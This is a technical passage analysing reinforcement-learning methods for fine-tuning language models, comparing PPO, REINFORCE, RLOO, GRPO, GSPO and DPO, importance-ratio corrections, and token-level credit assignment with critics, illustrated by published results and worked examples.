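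The gap between PPO and the vanilla policy gradient must come from λ, the clip or the ratio. The clip was rarely active, so the most likely cause is λ, which controls bootstrapping from the critic. The gap between the vanilla policy gradient and REINFORCE is only 0.3 to 3 points, and with 1,000 prompts, differences of up to about four points can arise by chance. Theory also predicts a near tie, since the two methods have the same average gradient. The experiment therefore supports the claim that modelling partial responses is unnecessary, but not the stronger claim that it is harmful. It also shows that this learned baseline reduced noise too little to justify training another large network.

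RLOO's baseline was more useful. It requires extra sampling, but it adapts to each prompt. RLOO also used its samples better than RAFT, a method that imitates only the best of several responses. With two responses per prompt, RLOO matched or exceeded the reward that RAFT reached with four on both Pythia tasks. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward, RAFT's performance fell much further than RLOO's, because noise can easily change which response ranks first.

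PPO's poor results on the dialogues should be interpreted with caution. With Llama, its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE, 61 for RLOO with four responses and 104 for DPO. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model gave a nine-word answer. GPT-4 was choosing the more helpful reply, so reply length probably explains part of the 20-point gap. The short replies are a real failure, but they may come from this PPO setup rather than from PPO in general. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO.

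### A policy with few likely tokens

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute their results to the pretrained starting policy. Earlier studies found REINFORCE too noisy for text, where the number of possible actions is huge, but those studies started from random or weak models. A fine-tuned model puts most of its probability on very few tokens. In the Llama model that Ahmadian and colleagues used, after the first token of a response, the most likely next token had a probability of about 60%, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens together had more than 90%. They argue that when few tokens are plausible, gradients vary less and large, destructive updates become unlikely.

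The measurement is convincing, but its link to the training results is less convincing. If the top token had a probability of 60% at each of 100 steps, the most likely response would have a probability of about 10⁻²². Whole responses and their rewards can therefore vary a great deal. Ahmadian and colleagues also didn't repeat the comparison from a weaker starting model, which would have tested the cause directly.

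A simpler explanation for why the clip was rarely active is that the experiments used low learning rates and only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy had little opportunity to move away from the one that generated the responses. In control tasks, PPO makes several passes over each batch. An experiment with many passes per batch on text, or a single update per batch in control, would separate the effect of pretraining from that of batch reuse.

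### Replies in favour of PPO

Two months after Ahmadian and colleagues' paper, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results with PPO. Its three changes were rescaling the advantages within each batch, using larger batches, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. The experiments trained Llama-2-7B on the same kind of Helpful and Harmless comparisons and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. PPO scored 0.718, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.532 before preference training. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties.

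Ahmadian and colleagues had found that DPO beat PPO by 30 points on these dialogues with the first Llama. The opposite result from Xu and colleagues suggests that the PPO in the earlier experiment was far from its best, although the base models, data processing and evaluation also differed. But Xu and colleagues did not test REINFORCE or RLOO, so they did not show that PPO's extra parts caused its success.

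Their own results suggest another cause. DPO learned from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PPO learned from new responses generated by the current policy. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly generated new responses, labelled them with a reward model and trained DPO on them, its score rose from 0.611 to 0.678, closing more than half of the gap to PPO. REINFORCE and RLOO also learn from newly generated responses.

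The three changes mattered little with preference rewards, where a basic version of PPO with batches of 64 already scored 0.706 on the dialogues. The changes mattered far more for programming problems, where the reward came from running test cases. On introductory problems, basic PPO lowered the success rate of a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama from 38.6% to 18.0%, while PPO with all three changes raised it to 44.4%. Success with a reward model on which basic PPO already does well is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will be stable with other rewards.

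A wider comparison had unfavorable results for PPO. A workshop paper, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, benchmarked sixteen algorithms, and its published successor, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), reports win rates for eighteen. The successor gave each algorithm the same computing budget, for a total of more than 3,500 training runs, and used 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on the Reddit summaries and the Anthropic dialogues. The win rates below are for training with a preference reward model. A 7-billion-parameter judge compared each method with the fine-tuned model it started from.

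| Method | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 56% | 59% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO, with new comparisons during training | 69% | 69% |

With only 200 prompts and a judge that was right about 70% of the time, gaps of ten points are close to what chance could produce, but PPO trailed on both tasks. The actor-critic method, which has a critic but no clip, did about as well as PPO. This fits the λ experiment, in which the critic did more harm than the clip. However, Spangher and colleagues tuned PPO's learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature but not λ or ε, the two settings most in question. They also mention experiments with the Tülu models in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO.

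Large developers have used the simpler methods successfully. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that RLOO was used to align Llama3-Nemotron-70B-Instruct and GRPO was used for DeepSeek-R1. These cases show that training at scale can succeed without a critic, but not that a critic would have made the results worse.

### An older result in favour of discounting

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had defended discounting, another part of the control algorithm. In its experiment, GPT-2 continued film reviews and was rewarded for positive sentiment, using an automatic score instead of human comparisons. Without discounting (γ = 1), PPO became unstable and exploited the reward, and a PPO variant called NLPO performed worse than it did with discounting. The paper describes γ = 1 as reducing text generation to a bandit problem and treats the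 results as evidence for the token-level view.

Discounting may have helped PPO simply by limiting how much it learned. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten tokens away counts for only 0.1% of its value, so it has almost no effect on how early tokens are trained. PPO's sentiment score with this setting was 0.511, barely above the untrained model's 0.489. A policy that hardly learns to raise a reward can't exploit it much. This would not explain why NLPO also did worse without discounting. Still, the experiment does not show that discounting is better than a KL penalty or a smaller learning rate, which can restrain a policy without favouring short or long responses.

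### When the samples come from another policy

REINFORCE and RLOO do not contain a probability ratio. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that PPO, GRPO and related algorithms include one so that they can take several gradient steps per batch. Longer responses have made this reuse more attractive, because a batch takes as long to generate as its longest response. Teams therefore generate a large batch and split it into smaller batches for successive updates. In some systems, generation and training run at the same time, and several versions of the policy can generate parts of one response.

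The correction for old samples follows from a single line. If μ is the policy that wrote the responses and π the one in training, then

E_π[ R ] = Σ_y π(y|x) R(x, y) = Σ_y μ(y|x) × [ π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ] × R(x, y) = E_μ[ w R ]

The weight w is the *sequence-level ratio*. Since a response's probability is a product over its tokens, w is the product ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T of the *token-level ratios* ρ_t = π(y_t|s_t) / μ(y_t|s_t).

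In the two-token example, the policy wrote A first with probability 0.6 and then another A with probability 0.5, and only AA earned a reward. If an update raises these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.6, the true average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.42. The token ratios for AA are 1.17 and 1.2, and their product is 1.4. AA makes up 30% of the old samples, and 0.30 × 1.4 gives the correct 0.42.

This weight is exact on average, but it gets noisier with every token. Suppose each token's ratio varies independently by about 5% in either direction. Weighting then reduces the effective sample size of a batch of 60-token responses to 86% of its actual size. With 1,000-token responses it falls to 8%, and with 10,000 tokens to practically zero. *RL on Language under Single-step Settings* describes the same problem in terms of overlap. Two policies can be close at every token and still put most of their probability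 on different responses. The replies in the Llama dialogue experiments averaged 17 to 104 tokens, which was too short for this problem to show.

Token ratios avoid this noise but, as Han and Hu showed, they are biased. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise, which is to multiply the ratios up to the current token. For AA, this *prefix ratio* is 1.17 at the first token and 1.4 at the second. It corrects for how often the new policy reaches the token and chooses it, without the noise of later ratios. The score still depends on how the old policy finished the response, so the correction is complete only if the advantage estimate also accounts for that.

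### One ratio for the whole response

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, keeps GRPO's comparison of responses to the same prompt but uses one ratio per response. *SSPO* (2025) gives it as

s = [ π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ]^(1/T) = exp( average of log ρ_t over the T tokens )

GSPO replaces the per-token ratio ρ_t in PPO's clipped objective with the sequence-level ratio s, so clipping applies to the whole response. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that sequence-level weights naturally match a reward that is also assigned to the whole response.

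Taking the T-th root keeps the ratio near 1 at any length. If one token in 1,000 becomes three times as likely, s rises only to 1.001, whereas GRPO's ratio for that token would be 3. But s is no longer the exact correction. For AA, s is √1.4 = 1.18, which gives an average reward of 0.355 instead of 0.42. The limits on s also need to be very tight. An ε of 0.2 would allow a 100-token response to become 80 million times as likely before the clip took effect. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO's tight limits can slow learning, and that a single ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit.

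The root has another consequence. As *HISPO* (2026) shows, the gradient for an unclipped response is

s × Â × (1/T) × Σ ∇log π(y_t|s_t)

The factor 1/T is the length division that Dr. GRPO removed from GRPO, so GSPO, like GRPO, discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes GSPO's normalization as preventing length bias, which is fair for the size of the ratio but not for the gradient.

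One experiment suggests that clipping by the probability ratio matters more than weighting by it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with a version of GSPO, then removed the ratio as a weight and used it only to decide which responses to clip. The learning curves mostly overlapped. Tight clipping limits would explain this, because every response that passes the clip then has a weight close to 1. GSPO seems to work mainly by discarding responses whose probability has already moved far enough.

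*Glasseek* (2026) builds on GSPO to train agents that search for information. It also describes a variant that allows a different advantage for each token and gives the same result as ordinary GSPO when all tokens share one advantage. *SSPO* and *HISPO* apply the ratio to units longer than a token but shorter than a response. *SSPO* uses parts of sentences, and *HISPO* uses segments that it finds from the model's uncertainty.

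### Mixture-of-experts models and mismatched software

A ratio can be far from 1 even when training has hardly changed the policy. Zheng and colleagues, also of the Qwen team, split each token's ratio into two factors:

ρ_t = [ old policy in the training software / old policy in the generation software ] × [ current policy / old policy, both in the training software ]

The first factor would be 1 if the two programs computed identical probabilities. The second measures *staleness*, which is how far the policy has moved since it generated the response. The token-level approximation holds only if both factors stay close to 1, so reducing staleness alone is not enough.

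Mixture-of-experts models make both factors worse. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. A tiny numerical difference or a small update can change the selection, and the new experts may give the same token a very different probability. *Routing replay* prevents this by reusing earlier selections during training. One version reuses the experts that the training software selects for the old policy, which reduces staleness. Another reuses the experts that the generation software selected, which also reduces the mismatch between programs. Either way, training optimizes a model with fixed routing, which differs slightly from the model that will later run with free routing.

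Zheng and colleagues tested these methods on their 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With one update per batch, a basic policy gradient with a correction for the software mismatch was the most stable method. This agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues, who found that a simple policy gradient was enough when the policy stayed close to the one that generated the responses. It was no longer enough when Zheng and colleagues split batches for several updates, and training then needed both clipping and routing replay to remain stable.

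Their experiments used automatic checkers, as did the GSPO test without weights. But the ratios contain only the policies' probabilities, so the same mismatch would arise with a reward model trained on preferences. It should be mild for short replies from a dense model and more serious for long responses from a mixture-of-experts model. The checker experiments do not measure how unstable training would be with a learned reward. Errors in that reward are a further reason to keep the policy from moving too far.

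### Limits that suit a large vocabulary

PPO's clip looks only at the token that the policy happened to sample. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it with a limit on the *total variation* between the old and new policies, which is the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others:

TV = ½ E_μ[ |ρ_t − 1| ]

The clip restricts |ρ_t − 1| for one sample, so in effect it relies on a single-sample estimate of this average. This estimate is poor when the vocabulary has a long tail of rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, its ratio is 10 and the clip takes effect, although less than 0.1% of the probability has moved. If a common token falls from 90% to 75%, its ratio is 0.83 and the clip with ε = 0.2 does nothing, although 15% has moved. CartPole has only two actions, so a single sample is more likely to reveal a large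 change in the policy.

*BandPO* (2026) makes the permitted range of ratios depend on the token's probability. For example, a limit of 10 percentage points allows a token at 50% to rise by a factor of 1.2 and one at 1% by a factor of 11. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty that also comes from total variation. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes how PPO's clip switches off the gradient once a token has moved too far in the favoured direction. A penalty instead gives a gradient that can pull the token back.

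*EPIC* (2026) combines the prefix ratio, which it identifies as the exact weight for each step in the token-level view, with different limits derived from the KL divergence between the policies. On reasoning tasks it outperformed methods with ordinary clipping, and it was competitive with routing replay while using less memory. These results favour returning to the idea behind PPO's clip, which is to limit how much the policy changes, but replacing the clipping rule that worked for robots.

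Recent theory also separates the critic from the limit on policy change. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, bound how far PPO can end up from a point where its true gradient is zero. The critic's errors feed into the policy update through a factor that, for γ = 1, is at most

1 − λ^(H−1)

where H is the number of steps. The factor is zero if λ = 1, the best setting in the preference experiments, or if H = 1, as in the sequence-level view. With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens it is already 0.99.

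The error from reusing samples remains even without the critic's influence. Its term in the bound grows in proportion to (1 + √H)² when the average KL divergence per token stays fixed, so increasing H from 100 to 10,000 tokens multiplies it by about 84. Su and colleagues make strong assumptions, including that the critic can represent the true values exactly, and their constants are conservative. The bound is more useful for showing how the errors depend on λ and length than for predicting when a large language model will become unstable.

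## Experiments on crediting individual tokens

Language models can learn from one score per response without a critic, but crediting individual tokens may still help. In the two-token example, exact token values gave the same average gradient as a single score, with far less noise. Real systems only have estimates of those values. Some researchers build the estimates into the reward by assigning part of it to each token, and others try to train a better critic.

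### Token rewards for preference learning

Comparisons of complete responses do not show how to divide a reward among tokens, so any division needs another rule or source of information. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes the division from the reward model. Reward models are normally transformers, networks in which *attention weights* determine how much each token contributes to the output. The method, Attention Based Credit, averages the weights behind the final score over the last layer and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. If a response scores 5 and one of its tokens has a weight of 0.2, that token gets a reward of 1. The token rewards add up to the original score, and the method needs no additional model.

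Chan and colleagues compared this with a single final score and with an even split across all tokens. All three methods used PPO with the same settings. The table gives the average reward per response during training. A sentiment classifier scored the film reviews, and reward models trained on human preferences scored the rest.

| Task and model | Single final score | Even split | Split by attention |
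|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On the summaries, the differences are within the margin of error. On dialogue, splitting by attention raised the reward by 0.77, but the even split achieved 0.66 of that without any information about which tokens matter. An automatic judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the one trained on final scores 69% of the time. The judge did not evaluate the even split, so we don't know how much of this advantage comes from the attention weights.

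An even split can help because, with λ below 1, a final score has little direct weight at early tokens. When every token carries part of the score, an early token receives some of it almost immediately and depends less on the critic. This fits another experiment, in which Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer. At 140 to 160 tokens, training on a single final score often became unstable, while both ways of splitting the score remained stable. They did not search for settings that might have stabilized training on the single score.

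They also argue that splitting the reward by attention is a form of potential-based shaping and therefore cannot change which policy is best. Their proof assumes that the text so far determines the finished response, which is true if the model always picks its most likely token. But the model samples its tokens during training, so an early token's reward also depends on what the model writes later, and the guarantee doesn't hold. For example, suppose one choice of second token leads to a score of 1, with 90% of the attention on the first token, and another leads to a score of 0.8, with 10% on the first token. PPO credits the second token only with rewards from that point on, which are 0.1 and 0.72, so it can learn to prefer the worse response. It is unclear how often this happens in practice.

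Reinforced Token Optimization, the algorithm by Zhong and colleagues, avoids this problem because each token's reward depends only on the text up to that token. It first trains a model with DPO and then runs PPO with the reward

r_t = β₁ log[ π_DPO(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ] − β₂ log[ π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ]

The first term is large for tokens that DPO made more likely. The second is the usual KL penalty. The last token also receives a small reward model's score for the whole response, which helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

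Zhong and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-corrected win rate was 13.2% before preference training, 17.4% after DPO, 19.5% after PPO and 27.0% after their new method, Reinforced Token Optimization. Their method matched PPO with about an eighth of the data. However, SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reinforcement learning, reached 25.5%.

The comparison with PPO changes both the total reward and its timing. To separate these effects, Zhong and colleagues gave the same token rewards at different times. In another version, they subtracted the sum of the DPO rewards from the last token's reward, leaving only the reward model's score in the total.

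| When the DPO rewards arrive | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| At every token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| At the end of the response | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| At every token, with their sum subtracted at the end | 27.5% | 19.2% |

Both columns are win rates corrected for length or style. Giving the rewards earlier accounts for most of the gain over PPO, and the version that leaves the total unchanged, which is true potential-based shaping, does about as well as the full method. If training used full returns, shaping would only act as a baseline, so such a large effect suggests that early rewards compensate for a critic that was a poor baseline or that PPO relied on too heavily. Since Zhong and colleagues did not compare their method with RLOO or GRPO, which have no critic, their results don't show that token rewards beat a single score in general.

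Attention weights and DPO only redistribute information that the comparisons already contain. *TLCR* (2024), short for Token-Level Continuous Reward, adds new information from a stronger language model:

1. GPT-4 receives a prompt with the chosen and rejected responses, and improves the rejected one with as few edits as possible.
2. A program compares the two versions. Tokens that GPT-4 removed count as negative, tokens that it added count as positive, and the rest are neutral.
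3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict the probability p that a token is positive, given the text before it. Neutral tokens have a target of 0.5.
4. During PPO, each token gets a reward of 2p − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1.

*TLCR* reports consistent improvements on open-ended writing tests over both a single final score and fixed token rewards of −1, 0 and 1. The comparison included ordinary PPO with a reward model trained on GPT-4's revisions, to check that the benefit did not come only from GPT-4's data. Unlike shaping, TLCR's token rewards change a response's total reward. If the discriminator scores neutral tokens slightly too high, at 0.05 each, 200 extra tokens add 10 points.

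Finer credit also makes it easier to optimize a flawed reward, so Chan and colleagues warn that their method could increase overoptimization. They saw no more of it than with a single score, but did not study the question in depth.

### What critics learn from final rewards

The other text experiments in this section train reasoning models with automatic checkers instead of preferences. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the value of an unfinished response is the probability that the model will finish it with a correct answer.

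This lets researchers test a critic directly. They can resume a response from any point, sample many endings and compare the share of correct answers with the critic's prediction. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) ran this test and found that PPO's critic was barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. Instead of using a critic, VinePPO samples a few new endings at each step of a solution and uses their average reward as the value. These estimates are right on average for any text, but they require a lot of sampling. Sampling two endings from each of 20 points spread over a response generates about as much text as 20 more responses.

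*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of critics on about 5,000 unfinished solutions to 1,000 maths problems, using 20 fresh endings for each solution as the reference. On problems new to the critic, its average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the average reward of 40 complete responses to the same problem, which is the kind of baseline GRPO uses. Training the critic on the test problems lowered its error only to 0.152, and its predictions stayed close to the group average.

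The critic works reasonably well as a baseline, because it came close to the average of 40 responses without needing any responses to those problems. But approximating the group average doesn't help with credit assignment, since that average is the same at every token. With full returns, every unfinished version of a response has the same training target, the final reward, which helps explain the result. A response of 2,000 tokens therefore provides 2,000 training examples but only one independent outcome, and the difficulty of the problem is the easiest thing to learn from such data.

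Chen and colleagues propose two estimates that need neither a critic nor extra responses. Both make up for the fact that different texts never lead to the same state. Numca treats two unfinished solutions to a problem as the same state if they contain the same numbers, and averages the final rewards of all responses that passed through that state. Hista compares the language model's internal representations of unfinished responses and averages the final rewards of the most similar ones, giving closer matches more weight. The table shows the average errors for a model with three billion parameters.

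| Estimate | Maths | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 40 responses | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, trained on the same problems | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.119 |
| Two fresh endings from each point | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.113 |

Estimates from two fresh endings are more accurate than the trained critic's in all three subjects, which supports the idea behind VinePPO. Hista is about as accurate as two fresh endings and takes much less computation. Numca does well only where numbers mark progress. On problems that Chen and colleagues selected for this property, its error was 0.132, compared with the critic's 0.159.

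More accurate value estimates improved training only modestly. When Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, average test scores changed by between −0.4 and +2.3 points across 14 combinations of model and training data. A likely reason is that Hista replaces only the baseline. Every token is still trained on the final reward of its response, so a more accurate value reduces noise but does not isolate the token's contribution.

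Another approach is to train the critic before using it. A critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model or the policy, neither of which has learned to predict how unfinished text will turn out, but its estimates affect the policy from the first update. VC-PPO (Yuan et al., 2025) therefore first trains the critic on responses from the fixed starting policy. Chen and colleagues describe such *value pretraining* as a way to reduce the initial mismatch, and note that it still requires a critic about as large as the policy.

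### One value for each prompt

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), short for Sequence-Level PPO, keeps a critic but doesn't use it to evaluate unfinished responses. The method was motivated by plots of a PPO critic's values over the course of correct and incorrect solutions. The curves for correct and incorrect solutions overlap for most of each solution and separate only near the end.

In SPPO, the critic predicts from the prompt alone the probability that the policy will solve it. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, the reward minus this prediction. If the critic predicts 0.7, each token in a correct response gets +0.3 and each token in an incorrect one gets −0.7. SPPO still clips each token separately, as PPO does. Unlike GRPO, it needs only one response per prompt.

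Wang and colleagues trained two models that DeepSeek had already taught to reason step by step. The table gives the average score on five sets of maths problems.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |

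SPPO leads GRPO by about one point with the smaller model and by less with the larger one, and some of the tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so the two methods are probably close in quality. SPPO's main advantage is speed. Wang and colleagues report that it matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast. PPO made the smaller model slightly worse, but with the larger model it achieved about four fifths of GRPO's gain.

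The larger model scored slightly higher, at 58.56, when its critic had only 1.5 billion parameters. Predicting how hard a problem is seems much easier than solving it, so a critic that only has to predict difficulty needn't double the memory that training requires.

### Does late separation explain PPO's failure?

Wang and colleagues blame the token-level critic for PPO's poor results. They argue that in a correct response, the critic's value approaches 1 before the end, so the advantage vanishes when it is needed. In an incorrect response, they say, the critic fails to penalize the steps that went wrong. They also describe the errors of token-level credit assignment as bias.

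Their settings do not fit this explanation. They ran PPO with γ = λ = 1, which makes the advantage R − V(s_t). The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors cannot bias the gradient.

Late separation would also do little harm in itself. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time, and the critic's value for a correct response stays at 0.6 until the last few tokens, then rises to 0.95. Most tokens get an advantage of +0.4, the same as they would get from a perfect SPPO critic. The last few get +0.05, which is reasonable because the answer is nearly settled by then and they contribute little.

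A bad baseline adds noise, but probably not enough to ruin training. For a problem with a success rate of 50%, the reward has a variance of 0.25. If the critic's value is off by 0.2, the average squared advantage rises by 0.04, or 16%. SPPO's results show that a rough baseline can be good enough. Its critic's predictions had a correlation of only 0.64 with the true success rates, and it predicted about 0.5 for problems the model almost never solved.

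PPO's settings may have caused its failure with the smaller model. According to the published training commands, PPO's critic had twice the learning rate of SPPO's in this experiment and half as many updates per batch. With the larger model, these two settings were the same for both methods, and PPO worked fairly well. PPO's critic also trained for 50 steps before the policy began to change, but this brief value pretraining did not prevent the failure with the smaller model. When Wang and colleagues gave PPO's critic SPPO's loss function, performance still deteriorated, and they stopped the run after 500 steps. These results don't identify the cause, but they make an inherent bias in token-level critics an unlikely explanation.

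### Control tasks with one final reward

If language itself were the problem, PPO should do well on control tasks with the same reward structure. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing five standard tasks to resemble the training of a language model:

- A policy first learned each task from frequent rewards. A new policy then learned to imitate its successful episodes, in place of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.
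- During reinforcement learning, the new policy received a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of the episode and nothing before.
- There was no discounting.

In the altered CartPole, for example, the policy earned the reward only if the pole was within half a degree of vertical after 200 steps. The other tasks, which lasted up to 1,000 steps, were driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop forward, landing a spacecraft and swinging a pendulum upright.

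PPO also had trouble in these experiments, and SPPO did at least as well on all five tasks. PPO's success rate stayed low or near zero on the hill and hopping robot tasks, while SPPO learned both. PPO was unstable on the spacecraft task and learned more slowly than SPPO on CartPole.

This suggests that the timing of the reward matters more than whether the agent controls a robot or writes text. In ordinary CartPole, a critic gets a reward at every step and can quickly learn that a leaning pole is bad. With one reward per episode, it has the same shortage of information as a critic for text, even though each state is only a few numbers and similar states recur. In the hill and hopping robot tasks, each update used eight episodes, so the critic had only eight outcomes to learn from for up to 8,000 states.

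The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of this explanation. It changed the starting policy, the reward and the discounting together, so a cloned policy with frequent rewards would have been a useful comparison. The result also depends on λ, which Wang and colleagues don't report for these tasks. With the common value of 0.95, a final reward would have almost no direct weight 1,000 steps earlier, and PPO would depend entirely on its critic. With λ = 1, the critic would again be only a baseline, and PPO's failure would be harder to explain.

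### Rewards for intermediate results

If late rewards are the problem, rewards for intermediate results should help most on long tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) tests this by rewarding segments of a response, which are longer than a token but short enough to show where progress happened. The method extracts a list of intermediate results from one reference solution per problem. After each segment, another language model counts how many of these results the response has reached, and the segment's reward is the increase in that count. A response that reaches the final answer gets credit for the whole list, so it can take a different route from the reference without losing reward.

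Fu and colleagues show that if each of a solution's n steps succeeds with probability p and only the final answer earns a reward, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). With p = 0.8, going from 8 steps to 24 cuts this ratio to about a sixth. Rewarding each step separately avoids the exponential decline, because a response that fails at step 20 still provides information about the first 19.

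Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on artificial word problems whose length they could control. In the table, n measures the length of the shortest solution, and the numbers are success rates after the same amount of training text.

| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
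| Intermediate results, one total for the response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Intermediate results, rewarded by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

At n = 8, rewarding separate segments did slightly worse than rewarding the final answer. At n = 16, most of the improvement came from giving any partial credit, even as a single total for the whole response. Crediting the right segment mattered most at n = 24, where it doubled the success rate and the single total did no better than rewarding the final answer.

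Rewarding each segment for logical consistency did badly at every length. A segment can be logical without bringing the solution closer, so this reward encourages a different goal. Jia and colleagues proved that some plausible step rewards change which policy is best, and this result shows that a poorly chosen reward can do more harm than good.

Rewards for intermediate results can also change which policy is best, because a failed response keeps its partial credit. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if some policy can always reach the answer, but a language model often can't reach it every time. Suppose the list has ten results, including the answer, and each earns one point. A cautious approach always reaches eight results but never the answer, while a bold one reaches all ten half the time and only four otherwise. The cautious approach earns 8 points and the bold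 one averages 7, even though the cautious approach never solves the problem.

Results on real maths problems were mixed. The success rate on new problems from the same source was 45.9% with segment rewards and 44.1% with GRPO. On two sets of competition problems, segment rewards did better on one (37.9% against 35.4%) and worse on the other (53.5% against 56.0%). Segment rewards outperformed every alternative tested on other problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, where rewarding the final answer gives the model almost nothing to learn from.

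### Giving the critic other attempts

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) relies on a critic to decide which tokens were good, unlike the methods above, and gives that critic more information than usual. To score an unfinished solution, a standard critic has to infer both the right answer and the policy's likely next steps. The new critic is a language model that also receives up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, each with its reward. The average reward shows how hard the problem is, and the attempts show which approaches usually succeed. The policy never receives this information, so it can still run without it after training.

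The critic must not receive the attempt it is evaluating. Manvi and colleagues state that a critic used as a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged if its extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. If the critic received the final reward, it could output that reward as its value, and every advantage R − V would be zero. When they tried this, the critic's training loss fell to zero and its values had no correlation with those of their main critic. Numca breaks this rule slightly by including a response in its own average. If no other response contains the same numbers, the estimated value equals the response's own reward, and using it as a baseline gives the tokens that follow an advantage of zero.

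Manvi and colleagues measured accuracy at nine points in each of 16 solutions, estimating the true value at each point from eight newly generated endings. The table shows the squared error by position.

| Critic | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| With other attempts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The standard critic was accurate only near the end of an attempt, as in the plots by Wang and colleagues. In the middle, its error was higher than that of always guessing 0.5, which has an error of at most 0.25. Giving the critic other attempts as input more than halved its error at every stage, although the test covered only 144 points. Adding more attempts kept improving accuracy, but slowly, with each doubling reducing the critic's loss by about 10%.

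A more accurate critic makes it possible to use λ = 0, where the advantage of a token is simply the change in value that it causes:

Â_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Suppose a solution starts with a value of 0.6. A mistake lowers the value to 0.2, then the model corrects the mistake and the value rises to 0.9, and the final answer is correct. With λ = 0, the mistake gets an advantage of −0.4 and the correction gets +0.7. GRPO would give both a positive advantage because the final answer was correct, and only averaging over many responses would show that the mistake was harmful.

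Manvi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 responses with different critics and settings. The table shows accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 80.9% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 58.1% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| PPO, standard critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% | 83.8% |
| PPO, critic with other attempts, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% | 57.4% | 79.8% | 83.5% |
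| PPO, standard critic, λ = 0 | 11.5% | 47.8% | 71.5% | 80.4% |
| PPO, critic with other attempts, λ = 0 | 29.3% | 70.3% | 84.7% | 86.9% |

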